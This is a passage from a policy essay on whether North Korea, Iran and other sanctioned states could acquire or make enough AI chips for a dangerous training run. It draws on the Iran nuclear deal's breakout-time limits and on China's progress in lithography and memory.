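The domestic journals, however, don't suggest hidden strength. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a South Korean study of the North's cyber and AI strategy, examined the first 2025 issues of three of them and found papers of one or two pages that apply well-known foreign methods to medical scans, air pollution and Korean speech. Military work is secret and may be better. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) describes one published military example, a 2022 paper on a battle simulation. Its software agent learned by trial and error, with rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. State media have also shown Kim watching tests of AI-guided suicide drones (Nover, 2025,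 *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones*). This is real AI research, but none of it needs a large computing cluster.

The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research body funded by the South Korean government, found that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia gaming cards in experiments. Parameter's *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research* gives the model as the GeForce RTX 2700, probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, a 2018 card with a tenth of an H100's memory. A second INSS report, summarised in Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*, found older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips in military, surveillance and hacking work. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) cites the institute's finding that researchers have concentrated on lightweight algorithms that need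 little power or data.

The only claim that North Korea is acquiring much more powerful chips comes from Daily NK, a news site that relies on informants. It quotes a source in China who said that North Korean state agencies were ordering top-end graphics processors costing tens of thousands of dollars each and smuggling them over the Chinese border. Gaming cards cost far less, so these would presumably be data-centre chips. But the claim rests on a single anonymous source who gave no quantities. A handful of such chips would be useful to a hacking team but too few to matter for training a large model.

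Evidence on domestic chip-making is indirect. State media said in 2019 that North Korean engineers had designed the circuit board of a new smartphone, but designing a board is much easier than making the chips on it. 윤 reports that even the latest North Korean devices use Chinese parts. Daily NK's source described agencies smuggling in ordinary processors and memory, which they probably cannot get from a local factory. North Korea may well have a small plant for simple military chips, but even Russia's much larger industry is several generations short of making an AI chip.

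Renting computing power would get around all of this. In its 2024 survey of North Korean research, 38 North warned that cloud services let customers use A100 and H100 chips without possessing them, while sanctions mostly cover physical goods. DatacenterDynamics noted that 38 North did not accuse any provider of serving North Korea. The warning is based on what the country could do, and no public case confirms it.

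### Crime with other people's models

North Korea gets much more out of AI in crime, where it can use foreign models through ordinary accounts. Its IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send the wages home. Together they earn up to $600 million a year, according to a UN estimate cited in CSIS's *Hidden Enablers*. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that an investigator observed one worker's job interview with an AI organisation. The worker copied the live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in the same worker that day, all for jobs in AI development. Since the third quarter of 2025, workers have also used faked video and altered voices more.

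The hackers have adopted AI too. In November 2026, Google reported that a suspected North Korean group had broken into cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe, partly by exploiting AI coding assistants to spread malware (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). OpenAI has banned accounts from North Korea, but *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) describes a propaganda video in which scholars at Kim Il Sung University studied a program that demonstrated GPT-4.

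None of this proves that North Korea wants to build a leading model. A South Korean intelligence official quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* spoke in 2024 of "trends" towards a generative AI of its own. According to the site's later article, *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else*, recent official speeches treat AI as a tool for national development. Russia's weakness in machine learning looked like a result of its chip shortage, but North Korea's researchers are also far behind, so Manheim's second premise holds better for North Korea. The country's IT workers may gradually make that premise less true. 38 North reports that some of them have orders to steal their employers' technology, and that the military intelligence service is reportedly setting up an AI research unit near the universities that train them.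 Under a 2024 treaty, Russia has also promised joint research in AI, although it has few chips to spare.

### Hoarding plutonium and hoarding chips

A plutonium bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium, which one small reactor of 1950s design can make in about a year. The metal decays so slowly that half of it remains after 24,000 years, so a state that evades controls long enough to build up a stock can ignore them afterwards. The state also does not need to be ahead of its rivals, because an old bomb deters an enemy about as well as a new one.

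North Korea would depend on foreign suppliers far more for AI chips than it did for its nuclear programme, which was largely domestic and needed suppliers only to fill gaps. The 100-day training run worked out earlier needs 10,000 H100s, and North Korea cannot make any of them. It would have to import them all, then import replacements a few years later. On this comparison, cutting off foreign supplies should work far better against a North Korean AI programme than it did against its nuclear programme.

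But the comparison assumes that North Korea wants to keep up with the frontier, which moves. If the danger instead lies at some fixed level of ability, the state needs its cluster only once, because the finished model is a file that does not decay and that anyone can copy. The parameters are then the equivalent of the plutonium and the chips are the equivalent of the reactor, so it would not matter if the chips wore out afterwards. Chips are also much easier to smuggle than plutonium, because they give off no radiation and can be hidden in a huge legal trade.

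The chip argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that North Korea could keep up in a long AI race, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could complete a single project. How much weaker depends on how many chips it could collect at one time, which depends partly on how much money it has.

### What stolen money can buy

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest such theft in history. The FBI attributed the theft to them and published hundreds of the digital wallets involved to help others recover the money. Freezing the money may be difficult (Reddy, 2026, *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*). A month earlier, the exchange Bitget had lost $351.6 million, and its chief also suspected North Korea (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange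 Bitget*).

The Indian drug company's 1,111 servers went to Russia for $300 million. At that price, the Binance money would buy about 23,500 servers with 188,000 H100s, enough to finish the 100-day training run in less than six days. But North Korea could not spend the money that way, because launderers take a share, the rest goes first to the weapons programme, and no smuggler has 23,500 servers to sell. That many servers would also draw more than 200 megawatts, in a country that 윤 describes as chronically short of electricity.

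A smaller project is more plausible. Ten thousand H100s cost about $340 million at the same price, slightly less than the Bitget haul, and would need perhaps 15 megawatts, which a small hydroelectric plant can supply. The chips would be hard to find. North Korea would most likely look for them in China, where C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still arrive through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. But Chinese companies also want those chips, can order more of them, and are less risky for smugglers to sell to than Pyongyang.

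Renting would be cheaper still. The same run takes 24 million chip-hours, which would cost $72 million at $3 an hour, about a fifth of what Bitget lost. North Korea would need a false customer, and it has a lot of practice with false identities. Its IT workers have beaten identity checks with manipulated photographs, and Americans have hosted laptops for them so that they appear to work from the United States. But a customer who wants 10,000 linked chips for more than three months is conspicuous, and a provider has good reason to ask who is paying. A few hundred chips would attract much less attention and would be more than enough to adapt and run a model that somebody else has published.

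## Iran: limits, inspections and sabotage as a model for slowing a programme

Iran is the more encouraging case in Manheim's nuclear precedent. It announced its first enriched uranium in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test, and as far as outsiders know it still has no bomb. Export controls explain only part of this. Iran got its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network, learned to build the machines itself, and went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013, mostly under UN sanctions. After that, negotiated limits, inspections, sabotage and bombing did more than export controls to slow the programme.

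Iran's own choices also complicate the comparison, because a government that stops short of building a bomb makes the measures against it look more effective than they were. US intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, believe that Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts suspect that parts of the effort continued.

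### The 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Its central idea was breakout time, meaning how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon if it broke its commitments. The negotiators wanted to raise this from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years. Senator Manchin's office's *Overview of the Iran Deal* and the Arms Control Association (2021) list the main limits:

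- Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent.
- It had to cut its stockpile from 10,000 kg to 300 kg, also for 15 years.
- For ten years, it could install only 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, all at Natanz.
- It could not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years.

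Iran also had to remove the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. Before sanctions relief began in January 2016, the IAEA certified that Iran had done this and had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

A rough calculation shows how these limits produce a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about enough for one bomb, takes some 4,800 units if the work starts from natural uranium. An IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, so Iran would have needed

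4,800 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.05 years.

Starting from the permitted 300 kg would have saved some time, and rearranging the centrifuges would have cost some.

The year gave other governments time to respond only if someone noticed the violation early. Inspectors had daily access to Natanz, and cameras and electronic seals covered the hours between visits. Inspectors also monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. If they suspected a secret site, Iran could delay them for no more than 24 days before it was in breach. Detection that early would have left other governments most of the year to respond.

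### The growth of the stockpile

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year. In July 2019, it announced that it would enrich uranium beyond the agreed level, according to Reuters' *The atomic restrictions imposed by the Iran nuclear deal* (2019). By April 2021, it was enriching to 60 percent. The first three breakout times in the table come from the Arms Control Association, and the fourth is a public estimate by Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State.

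| Date | Iran's enriched uranium | Time to produce material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | About 10,000 kg, mostly below 5 percent | 2–3 months |
| Under the deal | At most 300 kg, up to 3.67 percent | About 12 months |
| December 2020 | Well above the 300 kg limit | 3–4 months |
| July 2024 | Included more than 140 kg at 60 percent | 1–2 weeks |

Breakout time fell so far because most of the enrichment work comes early. Uranium at 60 percent has already had more than nine tenths of the enrichment that a weapon needs. Under the deal, Iran's 5,060 centrifuges would have needed a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Starting with 60 percent uranium, the same centrifuges could in theory do it in less than a week.

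The deal therefore gave other governments nine or ten months of warning, and did so for about three years. They conceded little in return beyond sanctions relief, though the deal's main limits would have started to expire in 2025. Its technical design worked, but it had no protection if its most powerful member left.

### Sabotage and air strikes

Sabotage began before the deal. Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to two years, and within about two years Iran had more centrifuges running than before. In April 2021 a blast cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent, so this attack may have brought Iran closer to a bomb.

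In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they put it at nine months to a year, according to Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story. The gain was thus somewhere between three and nine months. (These estimates include building the weapon itself, so they are not comparable with the breakout times in the table.)

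A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026. Two months later, the estimate had not changed. American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Israel had also killed leading nuclear scientists, which may have set Iran back further than the estimates suggest, since building a working weapon takes practical experience as well as published physics.

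The attacks on Iran did serious harm. Iran choked off the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis. The war had other aims too, so the crisis was not entirely a result of the effort to slow the nuclear programme, but the loss of inspections was. Before June 2025, inspectors were often at Natanz and Fordow and had reported no diversion of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Since then, Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and the IAEA can no longer verify where that uranium is.

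Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another gap. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

### UN sanctions and the position in late 2026

UN sanctions returned in late September 2025 through a procedure called snapback. As the U.S. Treasury explains, any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically. Because the vote was on continuing relief, a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. Snapback therefore avoided the kind of veto Russia had used to close the North Korea panel.

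The snapback mechanism did not by itself make the sanctions effective. Britain, France and Germany triggered it only in August 2025, six years after Iran's first breaches and two months after the bombing. Russia and China reject its legality, and China buys most of Iran's oil. Any delay the renewed sanctions caused is hard to separate from the effects of two wars.

Diplomacy has not restored the limits either. The United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. In July, American aircraft bombed Iran again for two weeks. By 21 November, talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute,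 mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities in the autumn of 2025, according to the IAEA (2025). A year later, they had access to only one, the Bushehr power plant. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports Iran's argument that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, could use inspectors' findings to plan attacks. Iran may have other motives, but this is a problem for any agreement that relies on both inspections and force. A government that expects others to bomb the sites it declares has a good reason not to declare them, and the same would be true of data centres.

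### Breakout time for AI

The 2026 essay that compared centrifuge parts with EUV machines also applies the idea of breakout time to an AI pause. It proposes capping permitted AI systems at a level low enough that a skilled and well-funded group starting from the best permitted model would need longer to reach a dangerous one than everyone else would need to detect the project and stop it. Banning only systems that are dangerous in themselves would give a violator a head start, because the violator could begin with a model just below that level and use it to speed up the remaining research.

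The essay counts an AI as dangerous if it can develop its successors without human help, or if it can help someone release a new deadly virus. It recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the real time is likely to be at least one year even if the estimate is badly off.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train with today's methods, and that all the computation used to train a permitted model counts towards that total. A violator has hidden 10,000 H100s, which perform about 1.26 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. Other governments need 12 months to find and stop the project. If the ceiling is 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a violator who starts from a model trained up to that ceiling needs another 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That takes 19 months, seven more than the other governments need.

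Then training methods improve, so that each remaining step takes less computing power:

| Computing power needed, compared with today | Breakout time if the ceiling stays the same | Ceiling that would keep it at 19 months, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 19 months | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Half | 9.5 months | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| A quarter | Under 5 months | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| An eighth | Under 2.5 months | None |

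After one halving, the violator finishes before anyone can intervene, unless the ceiling falls. After three, no ceiling is low enough, because even a violator who started from nothing would need only about 12 months. These figures are invented, but with any figures a fixed ceiling becomes less safe each time methods improve.

Governments could also limit chips. If the violator could hide only 5,000 H100s, every breakout time in the table would double. The essay suggests that a pause with a higher ceiling and tight limits on chips might be as safe as one with a lower ceiling and twice as many chips. Manheim's chip monitoring would then play roughly the same role for AI as the limit on centrifuges did for Iran.

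Lowering the ceiling would be much harder than limiting chips, because it means deleting models that people already use. The essay estimates that AI could take over its own development within one or two years, so a breakout time of two to three years would require deletions from the first day. It suggests starting with at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, though it calls this a gut instinct. Iran shipped most of its uranium to Russia in 2015, where inspectors could account for it, but nobody can be sure that a company or government has deleted every copy of a file. A ceiling also cannot push a violator back below the best open-weight models, because anyone may already have downloaded them. The essay places those models only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

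The biggest difficulty is measurement. An inspector who knows how much uranium Iran has, how enriched it is and how many centrifuges are running can calculate breakout time from physics. The example above needed a figure for how much training a dangerous model takes, which nobody knows. Counting FLOP leaves out the quality of the data and the methods, and tests of a model's abilities show what it can do now but not how much more work would make it more dangerous. With no agreed measure of that work, members would argue over an estimate each time the ceiling had to fall, and the country with the best model would have the most to lose by accepting it.

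### Iran's own AI and chips

Most recent information about Iran's AI plans comes from Iranian officials and state media, so it is a better guide to their priorities than to their achievements. Press TV's *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) reports a vice-president's claim that Iran ranks between 12th and 14th in the world. Even if that is right, a country can produce a lot of research without the computers to train a large model. Press TV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) describes AI in missile guidance, satellite imagery, air defence and groups of drones. In October 2026, the supreme leader called for more use of AI to strengthen security, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). In December, President Masoud Pezeshkian urged practical uses that would raise productivity,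 and small models can do much of this military and civilian work.

There is little evidence about what AI hardware Iran has. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University in Tehran unveiled in 2021, started at 0.56 petaflops, roughly what a dozen H100s can do at the same precision. But that is one publicly announced machine from five years ago, and it doesn't show what the armed forces or private companies have bought since. Some Iranian developers have avoided the cost of training from scratch by adapting foreign open-weight models. For example, Part AI, a company in Tehran, built its Persian model Dorna on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.

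Iran's chip-making is harder still to assess, but its drones offer some indirect evidence. When Ukrainian intelligence took apart a captured Shahed-136, it found that American companies had made 40 of the 52 components it examined. This suggests that Iran still depends on imports even for fairly ordinary electronics, though a manufacturer may also choose foreign parts because they are cheap. Manheim's premise that Iran is not a chip producer is plausible for AI chips, but the public evidence is much weaker than it is for Russia. Iran also has long experience buying what it cannot make. The Treasury describes complex evasion schemes that supply its missile, nuclear and drone programmes, and the networks behind them could also look for AI chips.

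## China: how far a sanctioned state has got in making its own AI chips

The reader who questioned Manheim was worried that a rogue state might build its own fabs. China is the best test of that worry because it has far more money, engineers and industry than Iran, North Korea and Russia combined. If China can't do something under sanctions, those three almost certainly can't do it alone. The United States blacklisted SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020 and restricted sales of chip-making tools in 2022, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. But Chinese fabs had already bought many of ASML's older machines, an advantage the other three countries lack. Every advanced chip that China makes still depends on those machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

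### Printing fine lines without EUV

The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of them, called immersion machines, shine it through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image. Physics sets a limit on how close together they can print lines. The smallest possible spacing is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens handles:

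193 nm ÷ (2 × 1.35) ≈ 71 nm.

In practice the limit is about 80 nm. But Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, and measured wires only 32.5 nm apart (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*).

SMIC uses repeated patterning to make finer lines than it can print directly. It prints lines about 130 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line. Then it removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Doing this twice turns every printed line into four. An EUV machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, could print the same pattern in one exposure. Repeated patterning needs more steps and more masks (the stencils that carry the pattern), and each layer has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

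SMIC calls this process N+3. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process of 2020 and about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's chip is much less efficient than current rivals, so the comparison with N6 makes it look better than it is. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, though Huawei's design explains part of the gap.

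Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could manage two more nodes without EUV, the first with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre and the second with about 164 million. Each would be harder and more expensive than the last. In its analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

### How many of the chips work

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC does not publish its yields, and the outside evidence is thin. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected serious yield problems on N+3 because the wires are so close together. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) reports that poor 7 nm yields were reducing SMIC's margins. Its gross margin was 19.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when TSMC's was above 60 percent. The most specific estimate for AI chips is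 a yield of 30 percent by the end of 2025. It deserves little weight because Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took it from a snippet of a Morgan Stanley report that someone posted on social media.

Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If defects land at random, the chance that a die (a single piece of silicon) has none is e<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a phone processor of 137 mm², which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to larger dies.

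| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, one of its two dies | About 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, one of its two dies | About 665 mm² | 18% |
| Near the largest die a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

This is probably why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller dies than its predecessor, the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, after Huawei bought wafers through a shell company, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Real yields may be better than the table suggests, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

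### Memory and packaging

HBM currently limits Huawei's output more than lithography does. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and forecasts that Epoch AI uses put this at 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

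Huawei has designed its new chip around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One version, the 950PR, probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones. It is meant for processing prompts, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Huawei saves its HBM for another version, the 950DT.

In September 2026, Huawei brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). By December, it was asking prospective customers to supply their own HBM for the chip, according to Peddie (2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei researchers also plan to present a custom memory in February with an interface twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. The shortage may ease if CXMT or another supplier can mass-produce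 this memory, but presenting a design at a conference does not show that it is close to production.

China is in a better position on packaging. Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and American rules do not cover most of the tools for bonding one die on top of another. Huawei wants to use packaging to get round SMIC's limits. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor across two stacked dies, and Huawei says this raised transistor density by 54 percent in a 2026 phone chip. AI chips will not use the technique until 2030. A stack works only if both dies work. At the yields in the table, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only about one in a hundred stacks of 800 mm² dies would.

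### Home-made lithography machines

SMIC's imported machines need spare parts and maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 and not yet law in August, would ban companies from servicing them as well as selling new ones. Chinese fabs have prepared by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to repair older ASML machines.

China is also starting to build its own immersion machines. Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 a year. One of the teams that Aishengna absorbed had earlier built a prototype, which the Financial Times compared to a model ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan. The first machines will go to three Chinese chipmakers for testing, and nobody has published how fast or how accurately the machines work.

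Lithography is by far the weakest part of China's chipmaking tool industry. In 2025, Chinese suppliers met more than 40 percent of domestic demand for etching and deposition machines but only 18 percent for lithography machines, which were mostly for old nodes and packaging. Chinese suppliers are still small abroad. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that China's share of the market for deposition tools rose from 2 to 7 percent in five years, while its main lithography company, SMEE, had only 4 percent of the market for one old type of machine.

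An EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. One obstacle is the power of the light source. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. In October 2026, a start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts that source three to five years from mass production.

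Experts interviewed in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years ago and that he had yet to hear of a fab using it for mass production. ASML's history supports their doubts. It shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not mass-produce chips with the technology until about 2018. If China took the same twelve years from its own prototype, it would reach mass production in about 2037. China may be faster, because it knows that the method works and has recruited at least one leading researcher who used to work at ASML. But it has to develop its own mirrors and lasers, which ASML could buy from the best companies in the world.

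### Huawei's output and its gap to Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. The table breaks this down by source of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
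| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Together these chips equal 880,000 H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents for the year. An Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

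Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips, up to 8,192 in one system. But its software is years behind Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips.

Estimates of China's factory capacity vary widely. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* puts advanced production at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which it called conservative. The two figures may cover different nodes, or one may measure production and the other capacity. Demand exceeds capacity on either estimate. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say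 SMIC's production lines are a more immediate constraint than chip design. Money is less of a problem, since SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC is also licensing its best processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on government orders.

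Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is the right way to judge who will lead in AI, but not whether sanctions prevent a dangerous project. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, 88 times the 10,000 in the training run worked out earlier. Chips whose memory is probably Chinese account for about 500,000 of those H100-equivalents. Export controls have kept China well behind the United States, but it still has enough chips for very large training runs.

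### Rapidus: the same task with foreign help

Learning to make advanced chips takes years even for a country that can buy everything it needs, as Japan's experience shows. Eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in August 2022 to make 2 nm chips, when Japan's own logic fabs had not advanced beyond about 40 nm. IBM supplied the process and trained Rapidus engineers at its research centre in Albany, New York. ASML delivered an EUV machine in December 2024, and Rapidus announced its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. It planned mass production for 2027 at a total cost of about 5 trillion yen ($32 billion), of which the government had committed 1.7 trillion yen by early 2025.

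Rapidus's schedule allows five years from founding to mass production, with every machine and an experienced partner available. That schedule is optimistic, because a prototype transistor is little evidence that a company can make millions of good chips at a price customers will pay. It is roughly the fastest pace a newcomer could hope for. A sanctioned state would have no partner like IBM to teach it and no ASML engineers to install its machines.

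### What a poorer state would need

The table brings together the time and resources that each effort has taken.

| Effort | Began | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, logic chips | 2000 | Over $7 billion of investment a year in 2023 and 2024; nearly 20,000 staff | 7 nm-class chips after about 22 years, on imported machines |
| SMEE and Aishengna, DUV machines | 2002 | 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of capital for Aishengna alone | First few immersion machines due for testing in 2026 |
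| Chinese EUV programme | Prototype in 2025 | More than 3,000 researchers | Light, but no chips |
| CXMT, memory | 2016 | A planned 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) for its main site | HBM two generations behind |
| Rapidus, logic chips | 2022 | About $32 billion; IBM and ASML as partners | Prototypes after three years |

A state that had to build its own lithography machines would probably need more than 20 years, because China has taken that long to reach the testing stage. If the state could import immersion machines but got no help from their makers, a reasonable guess is 10 to 15 years. That is faster than SMIC, because a latecomer can copy published methods, but much slower than Rapidus. The effort would cost tens of billions of dollars. North Korea could not afford this, since SMIC's yearly investment equals about a quarter of North Korea's economy. Russia and perhaps Iran could,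 if they were willing to give up a lot of other spending.

A state trying to make its own chips may find it harder to recruit engineers than to raise money. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, worked at both TSMC and Samsung before he led the effort to copy SMIC's advanced process from Shanghai to its Beijing plants. Few people have that experience, and most of them would not move to North Korea.

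A state could make a few working chips long before it could make a useful number. If it copied the Ascend 950, it would need 20,000 chips to match 10,000 H100s. Each chip needs two working dies of 400 mm², and a standard wafer holds about 143 dies of that size.

| Production line | Wafers a month | Yield | Chips a month | Time to make 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 1% | 7 | More than 200 years |
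| Pilot line | 100 | 5% | 358 | Nearly 5 years |
| Small factory | 1,000 | 20% | 14,300 | 6 weeks |
| SMIC-sized production | 20,000 | 35% | 500,000 | About a day |

(All the yields except the last are invented, and the times leave out packaging losses and the two or three months a wafer spends in the factory.) A government that shows off a working AI chip may therefore be decades away from a training cluster. But a factory with a twentieth of the output that Nikkei Asia reports for China would be enough for one large project, even with terrible yields. Getting from the laboratory to that small factory is the difficult step, and making enough chips after that is hardly a problem.

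The state would need memory too. It could imitate the 950PR and use phone memory, which is much easier to get than HBM. Ahmad and Wagner found recent Samsung memory in one version of Huawei's phone processor, although Huawei is on an American blacklist. Phone memory is slower, though, so training would be less efficient and the state would need more chips or more time.

### Old nodes, used machines and AI engineers

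A rogue state might not need a 7 nm process, so the threshold to watch is closer to 14 nm. GPT-3 was trained on Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip that needed neither EUV nor quadruple patterning. An H100 is about eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 80,000 V100s, which would draw 24 megawatts instead of 7. The extra chips would be awkward to connect and some would always be broken, but a determined government could pay to manage this. A 28 nm process would be much worse, since Google's first AI processor, made at 28 nm, could only run models, not train them.

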